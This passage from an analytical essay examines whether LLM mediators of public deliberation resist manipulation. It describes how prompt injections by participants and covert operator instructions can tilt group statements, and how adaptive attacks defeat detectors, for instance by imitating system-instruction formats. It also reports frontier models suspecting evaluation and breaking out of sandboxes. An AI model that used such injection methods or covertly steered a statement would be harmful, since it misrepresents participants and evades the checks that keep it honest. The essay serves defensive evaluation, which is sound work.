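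Participants in the Habermas Machine don't exchange edited posts for months, so these factors don't apply to it directly. But if a thousand people deliberate at virtual tables of ten, as Tessler and colleagues proposed, the system merges their statements in stages, and each person's view passes through the model three times. If every pass had the same pull as in the example, the average would go from 0.40 to 0.44, then 0.48, then 0.51, and a group mildly against the proposal would end up narrowly in favour. The simulated elections might correct some of this, but only if the reward model didn't have the same bias.

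### Did bias in the statements change people's minds?

The Habermas Machine's own results are more reassuring. Every group in the virtual citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. A bias in the model could have produced this pattern.

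Tessler and colleagues tested whether biased statements had changed people's minds. They calculated what share of the statements each group saw fell on the "agree" side of the group's middle opinion. If the bias had an effect, groups that saw more of these statements should have moved further towards agreement. The researchers found no significant link (coefficient 0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.15). A similar test found no significant evidence that statements on the majority's side drew people towards the majority.

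This counts against a large effect, but the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.25. The researchers' position scores for texts were also imprecise, which makes a real link harder to detect. For participants' opinions, the scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions people reported. More importantly, the test compares groups with one another, so it would detect little if a hidden instruction tilted every group's statements by the same amount.

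The test also can't show whether an operator could manipulate the result, because an operator can do that without changing anyone's mind. If the statement goes to a minister as the public's common ground, its wording matters even if no participant's views have changed.

### Haven't human chairs always had this power?

People who chair meetings have always been able to frame the question, invite the experts, write the draft and call the vote when it suits them. Human mediators may be worse than LLMs in this respect. In the 2024 study, outside raters judged the human mediators' statements more likely than the machine's to reflect the writer's own opinion. It would be unfair to reject LLM mediators for a weakness that every alternative shares.

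One difference between human chairs and a single model is that the model's bias can be the same at every table, so it doesn't average out. Suppose 100 human chairs each tilt their own table by about ten points in a random direction. The average tilt across all the tables would be about one point (10/√100). If a single model with a three-point tilt runs every table, the average tilt is still three points. Human chairs could share a bias too, especially if the same organisation trained them, but secretly coordinating a hundred people is harder than secretly changing one set of instructions.

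It is also easier to hide what a model does than what a human chair does, because everyone in a meeting hears the chair. Participants in the Habermas Machine never meet, so they can't easily compare notes. Córdova and colleagues compared a facilitator that addressed the whole group with one that messaged each member privately, and groups did equally well with both. Private messages can therefore be as effective as public ones, but the rest of the group can't challenge them.

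People may also assume a machine is neutral when it isn't. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that participants' trust in the Habermas Machine may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* (2025). Participants who think of the mediator as a calculation may not look for signs of favouritism, although they might if they suspected a human chair of it.

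A machine mediator could be easier to audit than a human one. Independent auditors can rerun a model on the same opinions and remove one instruction at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok, but nobody can rerun a meeting with a different chair. They could do this because X had published Grok's instructions. Even with full access, auditors need a way to judge whether a statement is fair, and they can't simply leave that to another language model. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models agreed only to a limited extent with human judgments of deliberation summaries.

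The operator may also have no duty to allow an audit. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law doesn't clearly require companies to test for biases of this kind. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. A mediator's declared purpose is to find common ground, so an operator who covertly steers it could probably argue that this provision doesn't apply.

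## What should a mediator preserve when the group is divided?

A group has no single correct statement, because several different ones can fairly represent it, and a mediator might write any of them from honest input. This makes manipulation harder to judge than it is for an image classifier, a program that labels photographs. If a few stickers on a stop sign make the classifier report a speed limit, it is wrong, because the sign is still a stop sign. Comparing a published group statement with what honest input would have produced can show that someone shifted it, but not whether it now represents the group any worse.

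### Three fair statements for six people

Suppose a council asks six people whether it should tax sugary drinks. Three say yes, because the tax would protect children's teeth. Three say no, because poorer families would pay the most. A mediator could write any of these:

- **A compromise:** "We would support a small tax if all the money paid for school meals."
- **A report of the split:** "Three of us support the tax to protect children's teeth, and three oppose it because poorer families would pay the most."
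- **A narrower point:** "We agree that schools should stop selling sugary drinks."

The compromise gives the council something to act on, but it attributes support for a tax to three people who came to oppose one. The report is accurate, though the council would learn little more from it than from a poll. All six agree with the narrower point, which doesn't answer the question.

The choice between the compromise and the narrower point also has political consequences. If there is no tax now, the compromise gives supporters much of what they want, while the narrower point preserves the status quo, which opponents prefer. An attacker can therefore succeed by getting the mediator to pick whichever fair statement suits the attacker, without making it write anything false. Gudiño and colleagues found that evenly split groups, where the right answer is least clear, are the easiest to attack.

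### Following the majority

The simplest standard is that the group statement should match the majority's valence, which is whether a text agrees with the proposal, disagrees with it or is ambiguous. If most participants agree, the statement should agree too. This standard is easy to check, and most people accept majority rule.

A group of six that is split three against three has no majority. Requiring the statement to be ambiguous in that case would rule out a compromise even if all six were willing to sign it. It would also mean that if one person switched to agreeing, the correct answer would jump from "ambiguous" to "agree", although the group had hardly changed.

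Checking valence also doesn't detect damage to the rest of the statement. If four people support the tax and two oppose it, "We support a tax on sugary drinks from 2050" has the right valence, and so does a statement that leaves out the cost to poorer families. An attacker who knows that testers check only valence can alter the date, the rate or the exemptions.

A majority can also be unfair. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If participants see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method elects the insult. The method is independent of clones, so the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one.

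### Asking participants whether they approve

Organisers could leave the definition of fairness to the participants and ask whether they approve of the statement, but people may approve because it says very little. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, warn that approved statements may be vague enough to hide disagreement. Tessler and colleagues accept that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce short, bland statements, although they found the statements in their small groups informative.

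Suppose four of the six participants approve of the compromise and all six approve of the narrower point. If an opponent of the tax tricks the mediator into replacing the compromise with the narrower point, approval rises from 67% to 100%, so a test based on approval would count the attack as an improvement.

Approval also can't show that an operator has removed a draft the participants would have liked better. Nor may approval in an experiment carry over to a real dispute. Lazar and Manuali point out that the volunteers in such studies had little at stake and were willing to compromise. They suspect that in a more heated debate, people would quickly sort the generated statements by political side.

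### Giving each opinion its share of influence

A mediator could instead give each opinion influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it. In the 2024 Habermas Machine study, Tessler and colleagues estimated this influence by numerically comparing the meaning of opinions and group statements. But a statement can resemble an opinion without being influenced by it. For example, "Although poorer families would pay the most, we support the tax" repeats the opponents' argument but rejects their conclusion. Tessler and colleagues call their measure imperfect for a different reason, that common ground often contains ideas absent from the original opinions.

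Chooi and colleagues define influence by what a group can prevent. Their standard, the proportional veto core, adapts an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in the early 1980s. Roughly, 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. In symbols, a group T out of n participants can block a statement if every member of T prefers all the statements in some set S to it, and

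μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here μ(S) is the share of the model's possible drafts that belong to S, and ε is a margin of tolerance. The smallest ε at which nobody can block a statement measures its distance from common ground, and 0 is the best score.

Suppose that, given the six opinions on the drinks tax, 50% of the model's drafts are compromises, 30% are reports of the split and 20% are narrower points. The supporters like the compromise best and the narrower point least, and the opponents rank them in the opposite order. With ε at zero, each side can block a statement if it prefers more than half of the drafts to that statement. The supporters can block the narrower point because they prefer the other 80% of drafts. Neither side can block the compromise or the report.

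Now suppose compromises fall to 48% of the drafts and reports rise to 32%. The opponents prefer 52% of the drafts to the compromise, so they can block the compromise. If compromises rise to 52% and reports fall to 28%, the supporters can block the report. A shift of two percentage points in the drafts changes which statement counts as fair, even though nobody's views have changed.

Chooi and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a group is evenly split between two statements. Detecting a shift of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² drafts, so a shift one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many. They conclude that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. An operator who controls the model's instructions can change that mix, which also changes the test of fairness.

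Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds. Each voter wrote a statement and ranked all 100 statements. Each method then chose or wrote a statement after seeing at most 20 voters and 20 statements. The table gives the average distance from common ground on abortion, the topic where the differences were largest.

| Method | Politically mixed voters | Conservative voters |
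|---|---|---|
| Voting rule based on vetoes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model that sees 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Model that sees descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Statement picked at random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

The Schulze method scored 0.011 with mixed voters, so its bias towards majorities did little harm on average. But an average can hide rare bad cases such as the insult, and an attacker would look for those. The results for conservative voters are more worrying, because a model given only the 20 statements did worse than a random pick. This suggests that it was expressing the common ground of some other population. However, the conservatives were simulated too, so the experiment may partly have measured how one model represents conservative views.

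*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* applies proportional influence to a lottery over statements. The lottery is fair if no group could use its share of the influence to get a lottery that all its members prefer. If the two sides on the drinks tax were irreconcilable, a coin toss between their favourite statements would be fair in this sense. Each side would have an equal chance, but the council would still receive a statement that half the group rejects.

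### Publishing several statements

A divided group could publish a slate, a short list of statements that express different views. Fish and colleagues propose a standard for slates called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of participants, k the number of statements on the slate, and u_i(α) a measure of how well statement α expresses person i's view. A matching ω assigns each person i a statement ω(i) from the slate, with n/k people per statement, rounded up or down.

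The slate meets the standard if some such matching leaves no group S, possible statement α and level θ for which all of these hold:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and its members would all rate the same statement at θ or higher, then at least one member must be matched to a statement that they rate at θ or higher.

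In a slate of two statements for six people, a group of three is large enough to deserve one of the statements. Suppose the three opponents of the drinks tax all rate a plain rejection of it at 9 out of 10. A slate with two versions of the compromise, which they rate at 4, fails this requirement, while a slate with one statement for each side meets it.

The standard treats each statement as a whole viewpoint. Fish and colleagues explain that if people could instead claim to be partly represented by several statements, the slate would be vague and inoffensive. They tested their process on abortion policy, drawing five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents. They then matched each of another 100 residents to one of the statements and asked how well it captured their view. Of these, 84 answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

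The standard also requires the slate to be balanced. Boehmer and colleagues describe a group in which nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. A slate with one equally long statement for each opinion would include everyone but suggest an even split. Their version of the standard divides the slate's total length in proportion to the number of people who hold each opinion, so the nine would get 90% of the words.

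A slate can meet the standard and still treat people badly. Suppose one mild opponent of the tax rates the plain rejection at 10 and the compromise at 9, while the other two opponents rate the rejection at 9 and the compromise at 2. All three prefer the rejection. But a slate that matches them all to the compromise passes, because the mild opponent rates it at 9 and no statement is rated above 9 by all three. An attacker could exploit this by pleasing the most flexible member of a group and ignoring the rest. Fish and colleagues considered a stricter version that would protect the group in this case, but showed that sometimes no slate can satisfy it.

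The size threshold is also easy to disturb. With 100 participants and five statements, a group of exactly 20 is just large enough to be guaranteed a statement. A single fake participant raises the threshold to 20.2. The group might still get its statement, but the standard would no longer require it. An operator could also remove the guarantee by shortening the slate.

The standard also doesn't help a mediator that must produce a single statement. With k = 1, only the whole group is large enough to have a claim, and the standard is met if even one member is satisfied, so a statement written to please one person would pass. Slates avoid the problem of a divided group by not requiring a common position, so they are of little use to a council that wants one.

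### Does aiming for consensus take sides?

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as a required outcome of deliberation and has no way to conclude that the participants' positions are irreconcilable. He points out that Jürgen Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. On this reading, Habermas wanted people to argue with a willingness to agree, but did not judge the discussion by whether they reached agreement. Palomo Hernández also holds that any result, and the procedure that led to it, should remain open to challenge.

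In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe thinks people lose their autonomy in a deliberation if they cannot contest how it represents their views.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation has to explore conflict as well as find agreement. The 2024 study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Without those measurements, he writes, it is hard to tell whether the machine helped them engage with each other or merely created an "illusion of consensus".

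Lazar and Manuali ask why a minority should accept a statement that goes against it. People who lose a vote can see how the count led to the result, but people who lose because of a language model's output can't inspect its reasoning, may not be able to reproduce the result, and can't rule out interference. Lazar and Manuali argue that procedures for settling conflicts of interest must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that a majority vote with protections for minorities and basic rights meets these conditions. They would keep language models out of formal decisions but see a use for them in informal public debate.

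Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground is what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which needn't be what they deeply believe. A statement of common ground can therefore say "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and can set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. The machine's statements are proposals for people to revise or reject. They also reply to Sætra that participants who never meet may speak more freely, and that whether a good proposal requires trust and empathy is an open empirical question. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards a view.

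The broader definition is a good answer in principle, since a mediator that is allowed to report disagreement doesn't have to invent a consensus. But the machine in the 2024 experiments wrote statements of shared belief, so its results don't show how well it would report disagreement. The reply to the worry about opacity is also incomplete, because anyone can check the rule that combines the rankings, but the drafts and predicted rankings come from models that nobody can fully inspect.

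Much of this criticism would apply even if nobody ever attacked a mediator. Better security wouldn't help participants trust one another, give them practice in arguing, or let them change their minds by meeting an opponent, so there is reason to doubt that even a perfectly robust mediator could replace deliberation.

The complaint about compulsory agreement bears on robustness. If a mediator has to find agreement among six evenly divided people, an attacker only has to influence which agreement it settles on, rather than create a false consensus. A vague statement lets an attacker change its practical meaning without making it look wrong. It also matters if participants can't contest a statement, since they are the people most likely to notice that it misrepresents them. If a minority can't rule out interference, even an honest result may fail to convince it.

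### Robust by which standard?

Suppose an attacker makes the mediator replace the compromise on the drinks tax with the narrower point about schools. With the ratings and the mix of drafts from the earlier examples, the standards judge this one attack as follows:

| Standard | Verdict on the attack |
|---|---|
| Valence | A slight improvement, because silence on the tax fits an even split better than support |
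| Approval | An improvement, from four people to six |
| Proportional veto | A failure, because the three supporters can block the new statement |
| Balanced justified representation, one statement | No change, because both statements pass |

A claim that a mediator "resists manipulation" means little without a stated standard for robustness. A developer who picks the standard after seeing the results can make almost any system look good.

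Whoever sets the standard for what a mediator should preserve partly decides who wins, which is a reason not to leave that choice to the operator or the model's supplier. Tessler and colleagues don't settle which principles of fairness are essential or who should run such a system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* suggests scoring statements on endorsement, coverage of the main views, attention to minorities and omission of important criticisms. Facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree beforehand on how much each criterion may count, and sign the agreement as a "deliberation constitution".

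The participants have a strong claim to choose the standard, since the statement will be issued in their name. Camden's panel did something similar when it set its own threshold for consensus. But participants can't choose neutrally once they know which side they are on, because a majority has an incentive to vote for a majority standard. People outside the group also have an interest if the statement will influence a law or budget that affects them.

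The public body that commissions the deliberation, and answers to those outsiders, could reasonably propose and publish a standard. The participants could then accept or amend it before anyone submits an opinion or sees a draft. They would need to settle whether the mediator may report a split, how large a minority must be to be entitled to representation in the text, and which parts of the statement matter besides its valence. Some participants will still guess which rule favours them, so the body could require the standard to have support from people on every side of the issue, as the organisers of the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues did for the demands.

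## Which defences have been tested, and how well do they work?

Gudiño and colleagues built a three-layer defence to preserve the majority's valence in a group statement. To test it, they simulated prompt injection by replacing one opinion in each group with an attacker's text. They measured the misalignment rate, the share of cases in which an attack changes the valence of the group statement. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, gives the fullest results, while the February 2026 version of Gudiño and colleagues' study shows more clearly where the defence performs poorly.

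### A detector, a summary and a tally

The first layer uses GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a language model that anyone can download, to detect texts that break a written policy. The policy forbids participants to give the AI instructions, mention it or try to erase other people's views. Software replaces each flagged opinion with the words "Opinion Deleted". The detector caught 99.31% of the attack texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions.

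The second layer rewrites the remaining opinions. A small classifier labels each one as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and another language model summarises the person's reasons in bullet points. The mediator receives only the label and the bullet points, so an instruction that the detector missed would reach it only if the summary preserved it.

For the third layer, the researchers trained the mediator with a reinforcement learning method called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). The mediator wrote six answers to each training prompt and received rewards for using a fixed layout, staying close in meaning to a statement written without an attack, and matching the majority. It learned to list every participant's stance and count them before writing the statement.

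| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector, labels and bullet points | 41.6% |
| Detector, labels, bullet points and GSPO | 20.2% |
| The same, with a calculator agent instead of GSPO | 29.6% |
| Preference training with added security measures | 46–47% |

In preference training, the model compares pairs of statements and learns to favour the one written from honest input over the one written from attacked input. The researchers tried it with two recent additions from security research, and it did about as well as the detector alone. The calculator agent is an untrained model that tallies the stances with a calculator. More elaborate versions did no better.

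GSPO accounts for 21.4 of the 37.7 percentage points of total improvement, so teaching the mediator what a correct statement looks like helped more than removing the attacks. But all these figures come from LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a current model.

### Why did a 99% detection rate leave so many failures?

If the detector removed more than 99% of the attack texts, the ones it missed can explain less than one percentage point of the 47.7% misalignment rate. Nearly all the remaining failures must have come from how the model handled honest opinions.

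The most likely explanation is that the model was unreliable to begin with. With no attack, 63% of its statements failed to match the majority. The researchers measured attacks only on cases where the original statement had matched, to avoid counting the model's own mistakes as successful attacks. But this also selects cases where the model matched by chance. When the detector deletes an opinion, the model writes a new statement from a different prompt, and that statement may not match. A model that matched the majority purely by chance would miss it in 63% of second attempts, so unreliability alone could produce a figure as high as 47.7%.

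Deleting an opinion can also change the correct answer. If a group is split three to two and the attacker's text replaces one of the three opinions, deleting that text leaves a two–two tie. Gudiño-Rosero recalculates the majority among the remaining participants to allow for this, but the mediator still has to write for a more evenly divided group.

The GSPO training also left out evenly divided groups, because cases with an ambiguous consensus made the rewards unstable. The model therefore practised writing only clear statements for or against. In the tests, 21.1% of originally ambiguous statements turned into agreement under attacks meant to produce disagreement. Between 27% and 29% of statements that had disagreed with the proposal became ambiguous. The final failure rate of 20.2% overstates how often attackers got what they wanted, because it includes statements that moved the opposite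 way.

An error rate of 20.2% is surprisingly high for a task based on counting about five labels, which an ordinary program could do without error. The model may count correctly but write a statement that doesn't clearly match the count. The true error rate could also be higher, because the classifier that labelled the opinions for the mediator also judged the finished statements. If it misread an opinion, the mediator and the test would share the mistake.

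### What the defence costs honest groups

A defence can damage statements even when nobody attacks. Gudiño-Rosero measured this over-refusal by comparing the defended and ordinary models on honest input. The valence of their statements differed in about 15% of cases. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because the ordinary model often failed to reflect the majority's view.

The February version breaks the results down by a group's net position, the average valence of its opinions from −1 (all disagree) to +1 (all agree). The defence worked perfectly against attacks that tried to reverse a clear majority. When it failed in groups with a clear majority, the statement almost always became ambiguous rather than switching sides. In evenly split groups, the first two layers without GSPO sometimes did worse than no defence. Even with GSPO, the mediator turned some evenly balanced groups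 into clear supporters or opponents, including when there was no attack.

Over-refusal stayed below 20% at most net positions but reached roughly 55–80% near −0.5. In a group of four, −0.5 could mean three against and one in favour, which is not a close split. The peak is isolated, so it may reflect a small number of cases. In the later thesis, more than 75% of ambiguous statements kept their valence under attack. The thesis also defines the majority differently, so this apparent improvement is not directly comparable with the earlier version's results.

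The defence can also rule out the compromise that a mediator is supposed to find. In the example of five people discussing the voting age, a classifier would probably label one of them as agreeing, three as disagreeing and the one who wants a local trial as ambiguous. The tally would then require a statement against votes at 16, even if all five could accept a trial.

The detector might also delete participants' opinions if it applied its policy strictly in a deliberation on AI regulation, such as California's, where people have to write about AI. It made no such mistakes in the test, but few of the test questions were about AI.

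### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in these tests came from 40 prewritten texts, grouped into five rhetorical strategies. The researchers used different texts for training and testing, but both sets covered the same five strategies. A real attacker could study the defence and design a new attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers from a model). They used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. For most of the defences, attackers' success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations. Under adaptive attack, the rates rose above 90% for most of the 12.

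In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly tries several texts on the defended system, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues automated this with search methods and reinforcement learning, and ran a competition with over 500 human participants. In a comparison on selected tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group eventually succeeded on every task.

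Some of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested closely resemble those proposed for mediators. Two used instructions to keep the model focused on its real task, and adaptive attacks raised the attackers' success rate from as little as 1% to over 95%. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts didn't look like commands, so a detector could have caught them only by also flagging more innocent text. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem, though Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

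GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was not among the 12 detectors in the study, most of which were small classifiers. It reasons about a written policy, so it might hold up better. But Gudiño-Rosero accepts that any published detector becomes a target for reverse engineering. The 20.2% misalignment rate therefore applies only to attackers who don't adapt, and the rate for those who do is unknown.

These researchers had some advantages over a participant in a deliberation. They had plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, could see how confident the detector was. A participant may also get only one chance to submit an opinion, but could first practise on a downloaded copy of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard.

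One response is to keep part of the system secret, though this also keeps outsiders from scrutinising it. Gudiño-Rosero suggests using a private model to write the bullet points, or choosing a model at random from a large pool, although the experiments used a publicly available model as a stand-in. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that secrecy offers limited protection. One defence depended on a hidden second task, and attackers who didn't know about it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who did.

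### How well do current frontier models resist injection?

Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, reports that adaptive attackers with 200 attempts per scenario had a 0.41% success rate against Mythos 5 on coding tasks, down from 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

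A model's resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on where the attack comes from. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. VentureBeat reports that no attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

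If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would almost always be enough. Even 200 were sometimes not enough, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. A persistent attacker could therefore nearly always succeed on a few tasks even when the average success rate is low.

These results suggest that the prewritten attacks that changed LLaMA 3.1 8B's statements would work far less well on a current frontier model. But the results come from coding, chat and computer use, and no one has measured how large the improvement is in mediation. A public body that wants to run a model on its own computers may also choose a small one, closer to LLaMA 3.1 8B.

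A low success rate is also less reassuring when many people can try. Suppose one injection in a thousand works, and an attacker uses 100 fake participants to submit 100 different ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Injection is also harder to resist in mediation than in tasks such as coding, where an assistant can safely ignore any instruction it finds in a file. A mediator has to let participants' text influence the result, including blunt demands such as "no compromise is acceptable". A model might refuse every obvious command and still give too much weight to someone who describes their own view as the only reasonable basis for agreement, and a test that counts only obeyed commands would miss this.

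Testing the newest models is becoming harder as well. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. Both warnings concern behaviour in general, but they also apply to a mediator that has passed an injection test.

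### Limiting what an injection can reach

Designers can limit the damage a successful attack does, instead of trying to recognise every attack. One way is to separate data from instructions, so that the model treats participants' words only as material to summarise. Nasr and colleagues tested one version, StruQ, which trains the model to ignore commands in the part of the prompt reserved for data. Their attack succeeded in every case they tried, often by imitating the format of a genuine system instruction.

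A stricter separation would limit what participants can pass to the mediator. If the mediator receives only "agree", "disagree" or "ambiguous", an attacker can change at most one label, and participants already control their own. This protection would hold however clever the attacker's text was, provided that participants chose their labels themselves. In the Habermas Machine, they already state how much they agree before they write. But a mediator that receives only labels can do no more than run a poll. Adding bullet points would restore participants' reasons but also let an attacker pass some text to the mediator.

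A human vote on the drafts offers another check, because an injected draft has to win support from people who can see that it is absurd. The vote helps only if the participants have a good alternative. The Habermas Machine puts four statements to a vote, but if all four come from a prompt containing the same injection, all four may be skewed. An operator could produce extra drafts that each leave out one person's opinion. In a group of five with one attacker, one of the five extra drafts would be free of the attack. With two attackers among ten people, the operator would need 45 drafts, each leaving out a different pair.

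No published study has tested either kind of vote against injection. In their attack experiments, Gudiño and colleagues used only the opinion-writing phase and stopped once the model had produced a statement. They suggest letting participants choose among summaries of groups of similar opinions before the mediator writes anything, but leave this for future research.

### Merging small tables into larger groups

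With the virtual tables that Tessler and colleagues propose, 1,000 people would form 100 tables of ten. The mediator would merge the tables' statements within each of ten clusters, then merge the ten resulting statements into one. Tessler and colleagues mainly wanted to handle large groups and let people inspect the intermediate statements, but Gudiño and colleagues point out that the tables would also confine attacks. An injection at one table would directly affect only one of the 100 table statements.

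An injection stays confined to one table only if that table's statement doesn't carry the attack into the next merge. The statement is input to that merge, so an injection might make the first model write text that misleads the second. The people at the table could stop this if their statement needed their approval before it moved on.

Layers also create a weakness that a single large vote doesn't have. Suppose every merge follows a simple majority, so that six out of ten inputs decide the result. An attacker needs six people at a table, six such tables in a cluster and six such clusters:

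6 × 6 × 6 = 216

If well placed, 216 of the 1,000 participants (21.6%) could therefore decide the outcome, whereas a direct majority vote would take 501. Blocking agreement would take only 180 (5 × 6 × 6), enough to control five of the ten clusters and force a tie. The share needed to win falls with each added layer. With 10,000 people in four layers, it is about 13% (1,296 people).

Random seating makes this far harder. If the organisers seat the 216 at random and everyone else opposes them, the 216 will have a majority at about one table in a hundred, but they need at least 36 tables to win. They would need about 57% of all participants to have an even chance of winning under random seating with ties counting against them, which is more than they would need in a direct vote.

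That calculation covers people who submit false opinions. Prompt injection needs far fewer attackers, because one successful attacker may be enough to control a table's statement. If every injection worked, 36 well-placed attackers could win, and random seating would raise the number needed for an even chance of winning to only about 80. Random seating is therefore a strong defence against a coordinated minority submitting false opinions but a much weaker one against injection, and it works best if the mediator at each table also resists injection.

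Who arranges the seating also matters. If the system fills tables in order of arrival, fake participants can sit together by joining at the same moment. An operator could also redraw random seating plans until one suited them. Organisers could prevent this by announcing in advance that a public lottery result will determine the seating.

Random seating puts honest minorities at a disadvantage. If 30% of participants hold a view, they will be the majority at only about five of the 100 tables, and almost certainly won't control any cluster. If each merge reports only the majority's position, the final statement may not mention their view. To avoid this, the mediator would have to pass on dissenting views and the number of people who hold them. Tessler and colleagues say the whole approach still needs testing.

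### Checks on the operator

None of these defences stops an operator who wants a particular result, because the operator runs them. An operator could use the detector's policy to delete inconvenient opinions and justify the deletions as a security measure. Outsiders and participants therefore need ways to check what the operator did.

| Check | What it could expose | How an operator might evade it | Evidence so far |
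|---|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Wording that tilts the statement | Use different instructions in the live run | Researchers audited X's Grok this way, but apparently no mediator |
| A log of every run | Discarded drafts and repeated runs | Do the extra runs on another account | Proposed |
| Independent reruns | A result that the announced settings rarely produce | Choose settings that already favour the result | Used on Grok, apparently not on a mediator |
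| Several models | A bias peculiar to one model | Pick models that share the bias | Researchers have compared models' biases, but not tested this as a defence |
| Participants' own checks | Missing or distorted views | Ignore the complaints | In use in some deliberations, but untested against a dishonest operator |

Published instructions and logs are useful only if they match what happened. Before any opinions arrive, an operator could commit to the question, instructions, exact model, counting rule and number of runs. For example, the operator could record these in a file and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. When the operator later publishes the file, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that it is the original. This would reveal changes made after the opinions arrived, but not extra runs elsewhere. Only an independent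 body that runs the system itself could rule those out.

Independent reruns can uncover a pattern of selection even without a complete log. Suppose auditors run the announced system many times on each of 20 questions, and only 10% of the statements on each question favour the operator. One published statement of that kind could be luck, but honest runs would produce ten or more across the 20 questions less than once in 100,000 times. The auditors would need the original opinions, which may be impossible to share safely in a conflict.

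Using several models would make it harder for one supplier to control the result. But models often share biases, so agreement between them doesn't show that a statement is neutral.

Participants can notice things an auditor would miss, because they know what they meant. They could check the rankings predicted for them, as Tessler and colleagues suggest. They could also check the wording, as reviewers did in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues and as users can on Habermolt.

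*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes the most detailed system of this kind. It would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, partly by comparing their meaning. Similarity doesn't prove influence, so the system would also remove a contribution, generate the clause again and check whether it changed. This could help organisers trace an injection, but it wouldn't identify an attacker with certainty, because one honest opinion can also change the result in a closely divided group.

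Participants could then challenge a clause. In the paper's hypothetical example, 12 of 200 people discussing transport want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, so one of the 12 objects and chooses from three new versions. Each person could make three challenges per round, and people whose group is under-represented could make more. Human facilitators would handle unresolved disputes, and independent auditors could read the logs.

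The paper estimates that computing would cost about $8 for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000. Facilitators' time would be the tighter limit, rising from half an hour to more than a day. Nobody has yet tested the system, and its challenge process could attract attackers. A hundred fake participants could file 300 challenges in a round, or more if they posed as a neglected minority. If the operator responds by restricting challenges, honest participants also lose their chance to object.

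## What would an adequate robustness test involve?

The three-layer defence has been tested only against prewritten attacks, and most of the other defences proposed for LLM mediators have not been tested against any. A public body that wants to rely on a mediator would therefore have to organise its own test.

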